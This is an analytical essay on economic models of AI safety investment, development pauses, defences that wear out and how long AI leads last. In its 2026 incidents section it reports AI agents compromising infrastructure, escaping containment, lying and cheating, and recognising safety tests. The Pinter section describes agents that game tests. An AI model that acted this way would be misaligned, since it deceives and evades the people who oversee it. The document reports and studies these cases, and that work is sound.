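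In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, depreciation of safety knowledge raises the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 87%. A constant safety share of 14.5% then lowers it to 77%, a 29% cut in the total hazard. If knowledge lasts, the same share lowers the probability from 75% to 58%, a 37% cut in the hazard. Depreciation hardly changes the best choice, however. If customers can use the freed computing power, a regulator who knew about the depreciation in advance would choose the same constant shares.

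Losing safety knowledge matters more for a regulator who has promised a fixed level of safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* caps the hazard at 0.049 a month and the delay to any stage of development at 12 months. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge, S, must therefore reach at least 4.05 by the end.

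Gan's plan is to give all computing power to safety research for a year and then follow the original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples during that year, the path then needs one eighth of the available computing power instead of one half, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. The plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the baseline assumes. If half of the early knowledge fades, research must be 107% as productive as the baseline assumes, so the plan fails even if the baseline is right.

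Gan also asks when a lab should pause capability research for 12 months and give the computing power from that research to safety research. In each case he rescales the hazard so that the risk without a pause stays at 75%.

| Safety research | Knowledge kept to the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause comes at once | Risk if it comes at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
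| Three times as productive by the end | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Equally productive throughout | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive by the end | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Losing half of the knowledge doubles the risk that remains after a pause, but by itself gives almost no reason to delay the pause. Delay helps only if stronger models also make safety research much more productive, and even then it lowers the risk by only three percentage points. A longer delay can be worthwhile if progress is slower. With a 36-month takeoff period and half of the knowledge lost, the best pause begins in month 21 and reduces the risk by one percentage point more than an immediate pause.

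Losing safety knowledge can also reverse the effect of a safety rule. Gan simulates a ceiling on monthly risk that makes a lab slow down whenever it reaches the limit. In the baseline, a ceiling that adds a year of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points. If half of the knowledge fades, the ceiling instead raises the probability by 1.9 points, because the lab spends more months near the end, and this outweighs the lower hazard in each of those months.

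### Knowledge that decays by the month

Knowledge can also fade while capability stands still, for example when researchers leave and nobody maintains their tools. The ordinary law of motion then applies:

dS/dt = σ y(s) − δS.

With the usual safety share and δ = 5% a month, S reaches 1.02 after 18 months, compared with 1.55 without decay. The final hazard is therefore exp(1.55 − 1.02), or about 1.7, times as high. The 5% rate is illustrative, but it is close to the 4% a month that Benkard found for production experience at Lockheed. At the 7% a year that Caballero and Jaffe found for patents, the final hazard would be only about 8% higher than without decay.

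The next table adds this case to Gan's equations, with his hazard functions and σ unchanged. The lab pauses for the first year, keeping the usual safety share, and then follows the full-speed path.

| What happens to safety knowledge | S after 18 months at full speed | Risk at full speed | Risk with a year's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts | 1.55 | 75% | 40% |
| Half fades as capability rises from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 87% | 67% |
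| It decays by 5% a month | 1.02 | 88% | 78% |

At full speed, the two kinds of loss are almost equally harmful. But a pause helps much less when knowledge decays by the month, because some of what the lab learns during the pause is lost before the dangerous models arrive. Someone who observed labs only at full speed could not easily tell which kind of loss was occurring, and so could not tell how much a pause would help.

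These figures probably overstate the harm from decay somewhat. Gan derived σ from the judgement that a pause would reduce the risk to 40%. If that judgement is right and knowledge also decays, safety research must be more productive than 0.086 a month.

Decay matters more the longer development takes. Under the common rule for competing labs, development takes 69 months. In that time S would reach 5.94 without decay but only 1.67 with 5% monthly decay, which makes the final hazard about 72 times as high. Most of the safety the labs gain from coordinating therefore depends on knowledge staying useful for years. With decay, they would have less reason to develop so slowly.

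Decay also weakens the case for doing safety work early. At 5% a month, knowledge from the first month keeps about 43% of its value by month 18, while knowledge from month 15 keeps 86%. But early safety work still takes less value away from customers, because in Gan's baseline the value to customers of a given share of computing power grows by at least 5.5% a month after discounting. With monthly decay added to his condition for the best timing, safety's share should keep falling relative to customers' share as long as the decay rate δ is below 5.5%. At δ = 5%, the ratio needs to fall by only about 1% a month, compared with at least 10% without decay. At a higher δ, it could be better to increase safety work over time.

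Safety knowledge that decays also has to be continually replaced. Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, perhaps because an advanced AI that is still under control can help to make its successors safe. If the state risk of the final model continued instead, the hazard would keep falling as S grew, provided there was no decay. With 5% monthly decay and the usual safety share, S could never exceed 1.72, and the hazard would level off at about 0.5 a month. Holding the hazard at the ceiling of 0.049 would permanently take 69% of all computing power.

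### Does safety knowledge last?

Some evidence suggests that safety methods become less effective as models improve. In 2025, several AI developers and outside testers reported that newer models sometimes recognised safety tests as tests. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, the result is less informative about how it would behave elsewhere, so testers have to build more realistic tests. This is a case of obsolescence, but it affects one kind of safety work and doesn't provide a rate that modellers could use for d or δ.

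Other methods may last longer, such as Nagaraj and Lee's example of removing a dangerous function from a system. A general insight into why models develop unwanted goals might also remain useful after the tools based on it have failed. A single S with a single rate of loss cannot represent this mixture, because the average rate of loss would fall as the short-lived methods disappeared.

The opposing argument is that better models help researchers make AI safe. Gan cites Amodei's view that current models let safety researchers achieve much more than they could a few years earlier. The mechanism is plausible, although Amodei's company sells such models and more research output does not necessarily lower the chance of catastrophe. If productivity tripled over the takeoff period, S would reach 2.13 at full speed instead of 1.55.

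Even with a tripling, the loss of half the knowledge would leave S at about 1.36 at the end, below the baseline. This is because the lab spends about 15 of the 18 months of the takeoff period in the lower half of the capability range and has the most productive models only briefly. A pause late in the period would give it more time with those models.

Obsolescence and rising productivity have opposite effects on risk, but both are reasons to do safety work later. A lab that delayed safety work for these reasons would also have to judge how close the danger was. In Gan's baseline, where knowledge lasts and productivity is constant, a short pause with the usual safety share does more harm than good after month 15.9. By then, the existing model is dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

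## Accidents that destroy capability and defences that wear out

Safety knowledge in Gan's model fades gradually and predictably. A setback can instead reduce a stock all at once, for example if a fire destroys a data centre or a court orders a company to withdraw a model.

### Random losses as extra decay

Suppose that setbacks arrive at random at a rate of μ per year, and that each destroys a fraction ℓ of the stock K. Over a short interval dt, a setback happens with probability μ dt and removes ℓK, so the expected loss is μℓK dt. Ordinary decay removes δK dt over the same interval. Adding the two gives the path of the average stock, M:

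dM/dt = I − (δ + μℓ) M.

This is the ordinary law of motion with a decay rate of δ + μℓ instead of δ, so the average settles at I/(δ + μℓ). With investment of 1 a year, δ = 0.1 and a 20% loss every five years on average, μℓ is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the long-run average falls from 10 to 1/0.14, or about 7.1. If δ were 0, the stock would grow forever without setbacks, but with them its average would level off at 1/0.04 = 25.

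The equivalence holds only if investment doesn't respond to setbacks and large stocks are no more prone to setbacks than small ones. Even then, it applies only to the average. The cases in the next table have the same average but vary around it by very different amounts.

| Average frequency and size of losses, with δ = 0.1 | Long-run average stock | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every three months | 7.1 | 0.3 |
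| 20% every five years | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 80% every twenty years | 7.1 | 2.6 |

The variation matters most for who is ahead. Suppose again that two developers start with stocks of 10 and 8. If both stocks decayed steadily at 14% a year, the lead would shrink from 2 to 0.49 in ten years, but the first developer would still be ahead. If both decayed at 10% a year and each developer also had its own random 20% losses, once every five years on average, the average lead after ten years would also be 0.49, but the second developer would have about a 40% chance of being ahead.

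The leader falls behind whenever a setback destroys a larger share of its stock than its lead makes up. Without setbacks, the two developers would be at 10 and 8.2 after one year. A 20% loss would then drop the leader to 8, below its rival. Recovery would be slow because decay would take 0.8 of the 1 it invested each year. It would need about seven years to regain half of what it had lost.

If the same setbacks always hit both developers at once, each setback would cut both stocks, and therefore the lead, by a fifth, but the order would never change. The average lead after ten years would again be 0.49. Predicting who will lead therefore requires knowing whether accidents strike one developer or all of them, as well as the average rate of loss. A follower has more reason to stay in the race if an accident can hit the leader alone.

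### When an attacker wears down the defence

Nagaraj and Lee's arms race between attackers and defenders contains a stock that falls for a different reason. The defender builds up a prevention stock P by removing or hardening functions that an attacker could exploit. The attacker's capability is a. The two change according to

da/dt = a (m exp(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξa.

Here m is the rate at which the attacker's capability would grow without prevention or decay, and θ measures how strongly prevention slows that growth. The defender adds π to its prevention stock per unit of time, and each unit of attacker capability opens new weaknesses at rate ξ. The stock loses value only by becoming obsolete as the attacker improves.

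The attacker's capability shrinks when m exp(−θP) is less than δ, or in other words when

P > ln(m/δ) / θ.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, m = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and θ = 1, so the threshold is ln 5, or about 1.61. At that level, prevention removes four-fifths of the attacker's growth, and decay cancels the rest. If the attacker's capability did not decay, no amount of prevention would make it shrink, although a defender could still outpace a weak attacker.

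The defender must also stay above the threshold after reaching it. With π = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, the prevention stock grows only while the attacker's capability is below 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Against a stronger attacker, a defender whose prevention stock starts above 1.61 loses prevention while the attacker loses capability. The outcome depends on whether the attacker's capability falls below 0.6 before the prevention stock falls below 1.61.

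The boundary between the two outcomes can be calculated exactly. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that the quantity

π ln a − ξa + (m/θ) exp(−θP) + δP

stays constant along any path. Setting it equal to its value at a = 0.6 and P = 1.61 gives the smallest prevention stock that will contain an attacker of a given strength.

| Attacker's capability at the start | Prevention stock needed |
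|---|---|
| 0.12 or less | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 5.98 |

A defender that acts early needs only a very small prevention stock, because the stock can grow faster than a weak attacker erodes it. If the defender acts late, it may fail even with a stock well above 1.61 and lose all of it. The attacker's capability then grows at a rate of 0.4 per unit of time, doubling every 1.7 units.

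One random event can therefore have a permanent effect. A defender with a stock of 2 can contain an attacker at 0.6, but if a breakthrough lifted the attacker to 1, the defender would lose even though its own systems had not changed. In a stable Richardson race, by contrast, a single shock's effects die out. Nagaraj and Lee leave random shocks out of this model, so this example extends their equations.

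Nagaraj and Lee also compare the costs of different defences. To limit the harm from reversible attacks, a defender must keep detection in proportion to the attacker's capability. In their example, with a discount rate of 10% a year, the present cost of maintaining that detection forever is 5 if the attacker never improves, 8 if it improves by 3.75% a year and 50 if it improves by 9% a year. Deleting a dangerous function costs 2 in every case. But they warn against treating the two as substitutes, because only deletion prevents irreversible harm.

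Partial prevention lies between these extremes. If the attacker's capability grows at rate g, the defender can keep the hazard of irreversible harm constant by adding g/θ to its stock per unit of time and replacing the ξa that the attacker erodes, which grows with the attacker's capability. Nagaraj and Lee find that, as g approaches the discount rate, partial prevention's cost advantage over detection grows without limit only if ξ is zero. Their case for prevention is therefore weaker if each more capable attacker finds new ways in.

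Prevention may also discourage the attacker from improving. In a separate calculation, Nagaraj and Lee let the attacker choose its capability once, after the defender's stock is in place. When θ = 1, one more unit of prevention reduces the harm from an attacker of fixed capability by 63%. The attacker also chooses 63% less capability because capability now benefits it less, so total harm falls by 86%.

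This race is between an attacker and a defender, not two AI developers. Neither gets a prize for being ahead, and they accumulate different things. The threshold result also depends on both sides following fixed rules. A defender that saw its stock falling would probably work harder, and doubling π to 0.6 would let it withstand an attacker twice as capable. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and the growth rate of attackers' capability as the main unknown. That rate may depend on AI developers, since attackers can use the models they release.

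### When a loss makes the next one less likely

In the attacker and defender model, losing part of the defence makes further losses more likely. A loss of AI capacity can instead make further losses less likely. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. It is an unreviewed working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

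Pinter's agents value their firm's profit, but they also value the score from an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work that the test is meant to measure. They divert some capacity to that task. If X is the total amount diverted, the probability of a loss that hits every firm in a given period is

q = 1 − exp(−0.5X)

in Pinter's example. The economy starts with a capacity of 1, of which the agents divert 10%, so the probability of a loss is 4.88%.

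Households save a fixed share of their income and use it to buy the next period's AI capacity. When a common loss destroys 20% of income, they save 20% less, and capacity falls from 1 to 0.8. Useful AI work becomes scarcer and therefore more profitable, so the agents divert a smaller share of capacity, about 7.5%, and the probability of another loss falls to 2.97%. About half of that fall comes from the smaller capacity and half from the lower rate of diversion.

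The risk stays lower only briefly. Under Pinter's equations, if no further loss occurs, capacity returns to about 93% of its original level one period later and 98% the period after. The probability of a loss is already about 4.2% when capacity reaches 93%. Because damage lowers the risk of another loss until households repair it, losses in such an economy would be more evenly spaced than in the earlier example, where a setback was just as likely the day after another setback as at any other time.

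The size of the effect depends on the model's extreme assumption that all AI capacity wears out after one period (δ = 1), so the next period's stock consists entirely of new investment. The common loss destroys income that would have paid for replacement machines, not the machines themselves. With δ = 0.1, a developer with a stock of 10 that invested 0.8 instead of 1 for one period would still have 9.8. Its capacity would fall by 2% instead of 20%, and the risk would hardly change, although capacity would take longer to recover.

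Pinter leaves gradual depreciation to later work, along with adjustment costs, which make it expensive to rebuild quickly. He also leaves open whether firms invest too much in AI when capacity builds up over time. That question matters for policy because a temporary fall in risk does not make a loss worthwhile.

The model also has no race, because the firms are identical and suffer the loss together, so none falls behind. If an accident hit only one of several competing developers, that developer would have less capability but might also feel more pressure to take risks. The laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model sometimes gambles for this reason. Pinter's finding that risk falls after a loss is therefore more plausible for a shock to the whole industry than for an accident at one company.

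### The interruptions of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026 after safety incidents. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Some of the training later resumed under tighter conditions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI added that the pause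 had not stopped all of its research.

A second pause began around 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days in a statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

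OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) reported this on 29 September in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street Journal. On the same day, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

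### Lost stock, lost time or changed behaviour

These events could correspond to three different changes in the law of motion. An accident that destroys capability lowers K. A pause leaves K unchanged but stops some of the investment I for a while. A lasting change in how a company works can raise or lower I, or shift effort from capability to safety, long after the pause has ended.

There is little sign that OpenAI lost capability. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article on a small Russian-language technology site, gives scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. The newer model did 5.2% better on a test called Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. Bloomberg attributes similar claims about the model's quality to OpenAI, so the comparison may overstate the improvement. But a loss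 of a fifth of the company's capability would be hard to reconcile with a better and cheaper model two months later.

The scores cannot show how much of the work on GPT-6.1 Astra went into its successor. If OpenAI had to discard some of the training, it lost part of its stock of capability, although what it learned from that training may still have been useful. The cancellation certainly delayed a product. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra might have, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched the earlier model.

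The two training pauses are better modelled as lost time. Together they lasted 25 days, or about 7% of a year. The loss of progress may have been smaller, because other research continued during the first pause, or larger, because the biggest training run was delayed for longer.

The difference between losing time and losing stock becomes large if incidents keep happening. Suppose a developer invests 1 a year, the decay rate δ is 0.1 and there are two incidents a year. If the incidents stop investment for a total of 25 days a year, average investment falls to 0.93 and the long-run stock falls from 10 to 9.3. If each incident instead destroys 20% of the stock, the effective decay rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the long-run average stock is only 2. The half-life of an average lead also falls from 6.9 years to 1.4 when incidents destroy stock, but doesn't change when they only stop investment.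 Modelling the pauses of 2026 as destroyed capability would therefore greatly exaggerate how quickly leads disappear.

A pause can still cost a developer its lead if a rival is less than a month behind and keeps working.

Changes in behaviour could slow progress more than either pause. OpenAI barred its research environments from the internet before it resumed training on 1 October. If such restrictions slowed its work by 2%, it would lose about a week of progress a year, and after eighteen months the loss would equal that from the 11-day pause. Nobody has published an estimate of the slowdown, and the net effect could be zero if the restrictions also prevented further interruptions.

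OpenAI also used the September pause to work on safety. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found software flaws that nobody had known about. The company therefore moved some effort from capability to safety, as Gan's regulator does, rather than just losing 11 days.

The flaws also illustrate how a defence can wear out even when the software stays the same. Agents had become capable enough to find weaknesses that were already there. The term ξa represents this effect in Nagaraj and Lee's model. The "attacker" in this case was the developer's own AI, so progress in capability eroded the developer's defences.

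How much OpenAI rebuilt is less clear. The Tribune reported OpenAI's claim that its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. But The Straits Times reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the fixes.

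In Pinter's model, risk falls because agents behave better when capacity has become scarce. OpenAI's capability, by contrast, kept growing. InfoCity reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity and was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "high" level for speeding up the development of new AI. If OpenAI was safer in November than in July, the reason must have been its new precautions, which have to keep up with models that are still improving.

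## Whether a lead in AI fades or grows

A developer that pauses for a few weeks may lose its lead only until it resumes work, or permanently, depending on whether leads in AI tend to fade or grow. Some argue that leads tend to fade because rivals can imitate, invest and catch up, as they did with earlier technologies. Others argue that leads tend to grow because better AI speeds up AI research, wider use yields lessons for improving it, and the income pays for more computing power.

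Write g for the lead, f for the rate at which it feeds its own growth, and e for the rate at which decay, imitation and spillovers erode it. Then

dg/dt = (f − e) g.

As in the earlier example of investment responses, the lead grows if feedback exceeds erosion and shrinks otherwise.

Continuous noise adds a random term, σ dW, where W is Brownian motion. Shocks fade when erosion is stronger, as they did in the earlier examples with decay. When feedback is stronger, each shock grows along with the lead, and the earliest shocks have the longest to grow. One developer eventually pulls away for good. A developer with an initial lead of g₀ is the one that does so with probability

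Φ(g₀ √(2(f − e)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table uses σ = 0.5.

| Feedback minus erosion, per year | Chance that a developer with a lead of 1 wins in the long run | If two developers start level, chance that whoever is ahead after a year wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 66% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 79% |

Near the boundary between fading and growing leads, a developer with a head start can easily lose it to bad luck, because feedback takes many years to make the lead secure. Strong feedback protects an existing lead, but it also means that if two developers start level, luck in the first year may determine which one is ahead in the long run.

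### Three gaps that feed each other

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two blocs of countries competing over artificial general intelligence. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful time. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology quality (x), in how widely their economies use AI as labour (z), and in hardware (h):

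dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + λ₃h + μy.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades.

Each λ describes how the size of a gap affects its own growth. A negative λ means the gap shrinks through imitation and catch-up, and at −0.14 it would halve in about five years. Only λ₁ can be positive, in which case the gap grows because the leader uses its better AI to improve AI faster. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

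The gaps also feed back on one another. The leader learns from deployment how to improve its technology (β), better technology leads to wider deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for hardware (μ). If the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap, shortages of chips, data centres or electricity hold deployment back at a rate set by τ.

The income gap is y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z), where k is the gap in ordinary capital. When hardware is short, h replaces z. Sytsma distinguishes four cases, based on whether hardware is short and how quickly capital adjusts.

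| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Lead grows if λ₁ + λ₂ > 0 or βρ > λ₁λ₂ | Lead grows if λ₁ + λ₃ + μ > 0 or βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ) |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same conditions, but income diverges more slowly | Lead grows if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ), or if delayed feedback through capital is too strong |

In each product inequality, the left side is feedback and, as long as λ₁ is negative, the right side is erosion. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, all three gaps erode at a rate of 0.15, with β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. Each gap would halve in 4.6 years by itself. If hardware is plentiful, βρ is 0.08 and λ₁λ₂ is only 0.0225, so the lead grows, eventually doubling every 5.2 years. If hardware is short, βμ is 0.01 and the erosion side is 0.015, so the lead shrinks, but slowly, eventually halving about every 32 years.

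With short-lived hardware, the lead is close to the boundary between fading and growing. It would grow if the leader raised μ from 0.05 to more than 0.064, which in Sytsma's calibration roughly means raising extra spending on AI infrastructure from 5% to more than 6.4% of national income. Random shocks would also matter more in this case. If the lead is treated as a single gap with a half-life of 32 years, it would vary about 2.6 times as widely as one that simply eroded at a rate of 0.15 a year.

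### How often dominance arises

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma draws them at random from wide ranges.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology's effect on itself, λ₁ | −0.30 to 0.50 | Depreciation of research; estimates for automated AI research |
| Erosion of the deployment gap, λ₂ | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Erosion of the hardware gap, λ₃ | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip plants and data centres |
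| Learning from deployment, β, and deployment from better technology, ρ | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |
| Hardware investment from income, μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | Present spending up to wartime mobilisation |
| Strength of the hardware limit, τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

The technology gap erodes partly because of a standard assumption that research becomes obsolete at 15% a year. But if both blocs stopped investing, each would lose 15% of its knowledge a year and the ratio between them would stay the same. The proportional gap closes only if the follower keeps replacing what it loses.

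The upper limit for λ₁ depends on guesses about how much of an advantage the leader would keep. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards technology quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up persists as a gap between the blocs. These numbers give 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the speed-up persisted, the limit would be 0.21.

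Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of four head-start lengths and two speeds of capital adjustment. These are the combined outcomes after 20 years.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The system pulls the blocs back together | 844 | 21% |
| The lead reinforces itself but stays below 100 times the follower's income | 1,132 | 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 2,024 | 51% |

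In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. A lead can therefore meet the mathematical condition for divergence and still stay small for a long time.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁ and took about ten years on average. The other 82 were slower. In 80 of them, the leader reinvested its income in hardware, and in the other 2, the only cause was feedback between deployment and technology. So dominance does not require an intelligence explosion. Feedback between deployment and technology rarely produces dominance by itself because deployment soon reaches the hardware limit.

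These shares depend heavily on the range for λ₁. Every value between −0.30 and 0.50 is equally likely, so about 62.5% of the runs, or 2,500, start with a positive value, and all of those diverge under the stability conditions. About 78% of them reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If a positive λ₁ had only a 10% chance and everything else stayed the same, about 13% of runs would be expected to reach a hundredfold gap, instead of 51%.

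A longer head start changes the size of the lead, but not whether the lead reinforces itself. When capital adjusts quickly, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raises the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share that converge stays close to 20%. In a linear model, the starting gap cannot change the balance between feedback and erosion.

Sytsma draws the parameters once for each run, and the equations then determine the whole 20 years, with no randomness during the race. He acknowledges that the model treats innovation as deterministic and leaves out breakthroughs. The 51% is therefore a share of parameter combinations, not the probability that a particular leader will become dominant. Since the leader starts with every advantage and no shock can reverse them, the follower can catch up but never overtake. Random shocks during the race would make overtaking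 possible, especially in the runs that diverge slowly.

The model also assumes that the rates stay constant, that AI can replace human labour perfectly, and that AI never escapes control. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off, though possibly only after becoming very large.

### The cost of waiting to intervene

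Sytsma next considers a follower that acts once the leader's income is five times its own. In the more effective policy, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to computing power and slows its investment in hardware. The policy's medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth and λ₁ by 0.04.

| Strength of denial | Hundredfold gap avoided, with intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
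|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |

The results without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs, so the percentages are imprecise. The success rate with an intelligence explosion is low partly because the policy is small. It subtracts 0.04 from λ₁, which can be as high as 0.5, so λ₁ usually stays positive. A second policy, which limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries, avoids a hundredfold gap in fewer than 1% of runs with an intelligence explosion and at most 19% of runs without one.

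The same policy gains the follower less time if it starts later. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's grows at 30% a year, and a policy reduces this to 10%. If the follower acts when the ratio is 2, the policy postpones a hundredfold gap by 12.6 years. If the follower waits until the ratio is 5, the policy postpones the gap by 7.0 years, and if it waits until the ratio is 20, by 2.9 years.

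Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this most strongly when there is an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial works in about a quarter of cases if the follower applies it early, but the success rate soon falls. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial works almost equally well over a range of early starting points. A policy strong enough to push feedback below erosion shrinks the lead no matter when it begins, so the follower can wait somewhat longer.

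### When the leader controls imitation

*The Power Game* (2026), a draft paper about two competing AI laboratories, makes imitation partly the leader's choice. The capability gap g between them follows

g(t+1) = (1 − m) g(t) + x₁ − x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are their training efforts and m is the share of the gap that imitation closes each period. This is the earlier rule for a lead, with imitation in place of decay.

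Two equally capable laboratories cannot both stop training in equilibrium, because a small effort by either one brings a gain proportional to the effort and a cost proportional to its square, so the gain exceeds the cost if the effort is small enough. The market has two parts. In one, the first laboratory to solve a problem takes the prize. In the other, laboratories sell services repeatedly, and the better one earns the difference in quality while the other earns nothing. If the two parts are equally important, a small improvement is worth five times as much to a laboratory just ahead as to one just behind.

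The leader therefore has a stronger immediate reason to train, which could sustain its lead despite imitation. But the draft does not prove that it would. The idea of a defended lead comes from earlier work on patent races, and the draft's only computed example covers three periods and is not fitted to data. The game may have several equilibria, and the draft includes no random shocks to research, so it does not predict how long a lead lasts.

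Its most useful addition is that a leader's willingness to sell access to its model may depend on the size of its lead. Selling access may help the buyer learn to compete. When the two are nearly level, the leader can charge little more than the buyer's own technology is worth, so it refuses access if what the buyer learns would hurt it. In an example with the draft's formula, profit is about 10% of revenue at a lead of 0.1 and 63% at a lead of 1. A leader that is far enough ahead may start selling again. Imitation could therefore be slowest when the laboratories are close and speed up once one is well ahead. If so, Sytsma's constant erosion rates would understate how long small leads last and overstate how long large ones last.

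The draft also suggests a limit on reinvestment. If the supply of computing power is fixed and household spending on AI services is constant, using half of the supply for training doubles the price, and using 90% makes it ten times as high as it would be with no training. Going from half to 90% gives laboratories 1.8 times as much computing power for nine times the money. In the short run, much of a leader's extra income might therefore go to chip owners, which would weaken the feedback from income to hardware in Sytsma's model.

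### How fast a follower catches a leader that stops

Imitation behaves differently when the leader halts, because there is soon less left to copy. In another working paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower that advances through its own research, at speed a, and by absorbing a share m of the gap G per month. Once the leader stops,

dG/dt = −a − mG,

and the follower catches up after

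T = ln(1 + mG₀/a) / m

months, where G₀ is the gap at the time of the halt. Imitation alone would never quite close the gap. The follower's own research makes the time finite.

Suppose the follower's own research adds 1 step a month, the gap is 29.5 steps, and m is 0.133. The follower then advances 4.9 steps a month, so it is six months behind a leader moving at the same speed. But if the leader halts, the follower takes twelve months to catch up, closing 69% of the gap in the first six.

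A lucky discovery by the follower would therefore save more time late in a halt. In this example, a breakthrough of 5 steps would save about 1.1 months on the first day, when the follower would soon have copied much of the same knowledge anyway. After six months, it would save 2.7 months. Gan's model of the follower does not include such shocks.

If the leader slows to a speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/m, so the follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a. In Gan's full calibration, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely with only 0.86% of its computing power in capability research, because imitation provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan derives the 81% from assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time rather than from measurement.

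During a joint pause, neither side's capability changes, but computing power keeps growing, so a follower that secretly resumed research would advance faster the later it began. It would catch up in 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The leader would therefore have less time to respond the longer the pause had lasted.

Gan uses these times to ask how long two countries would keep to a monitored pause. In an example with invented payoffs, they would stop paying for enough monitoring after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.

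Followers that depend less on imitation are harder to keep behind. If the follower in the calibration still started six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### How long AI leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of AI capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took first place, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

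The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but this counts changes in the leading model, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and together they kept the company ahead for at least 194 consecutive days.

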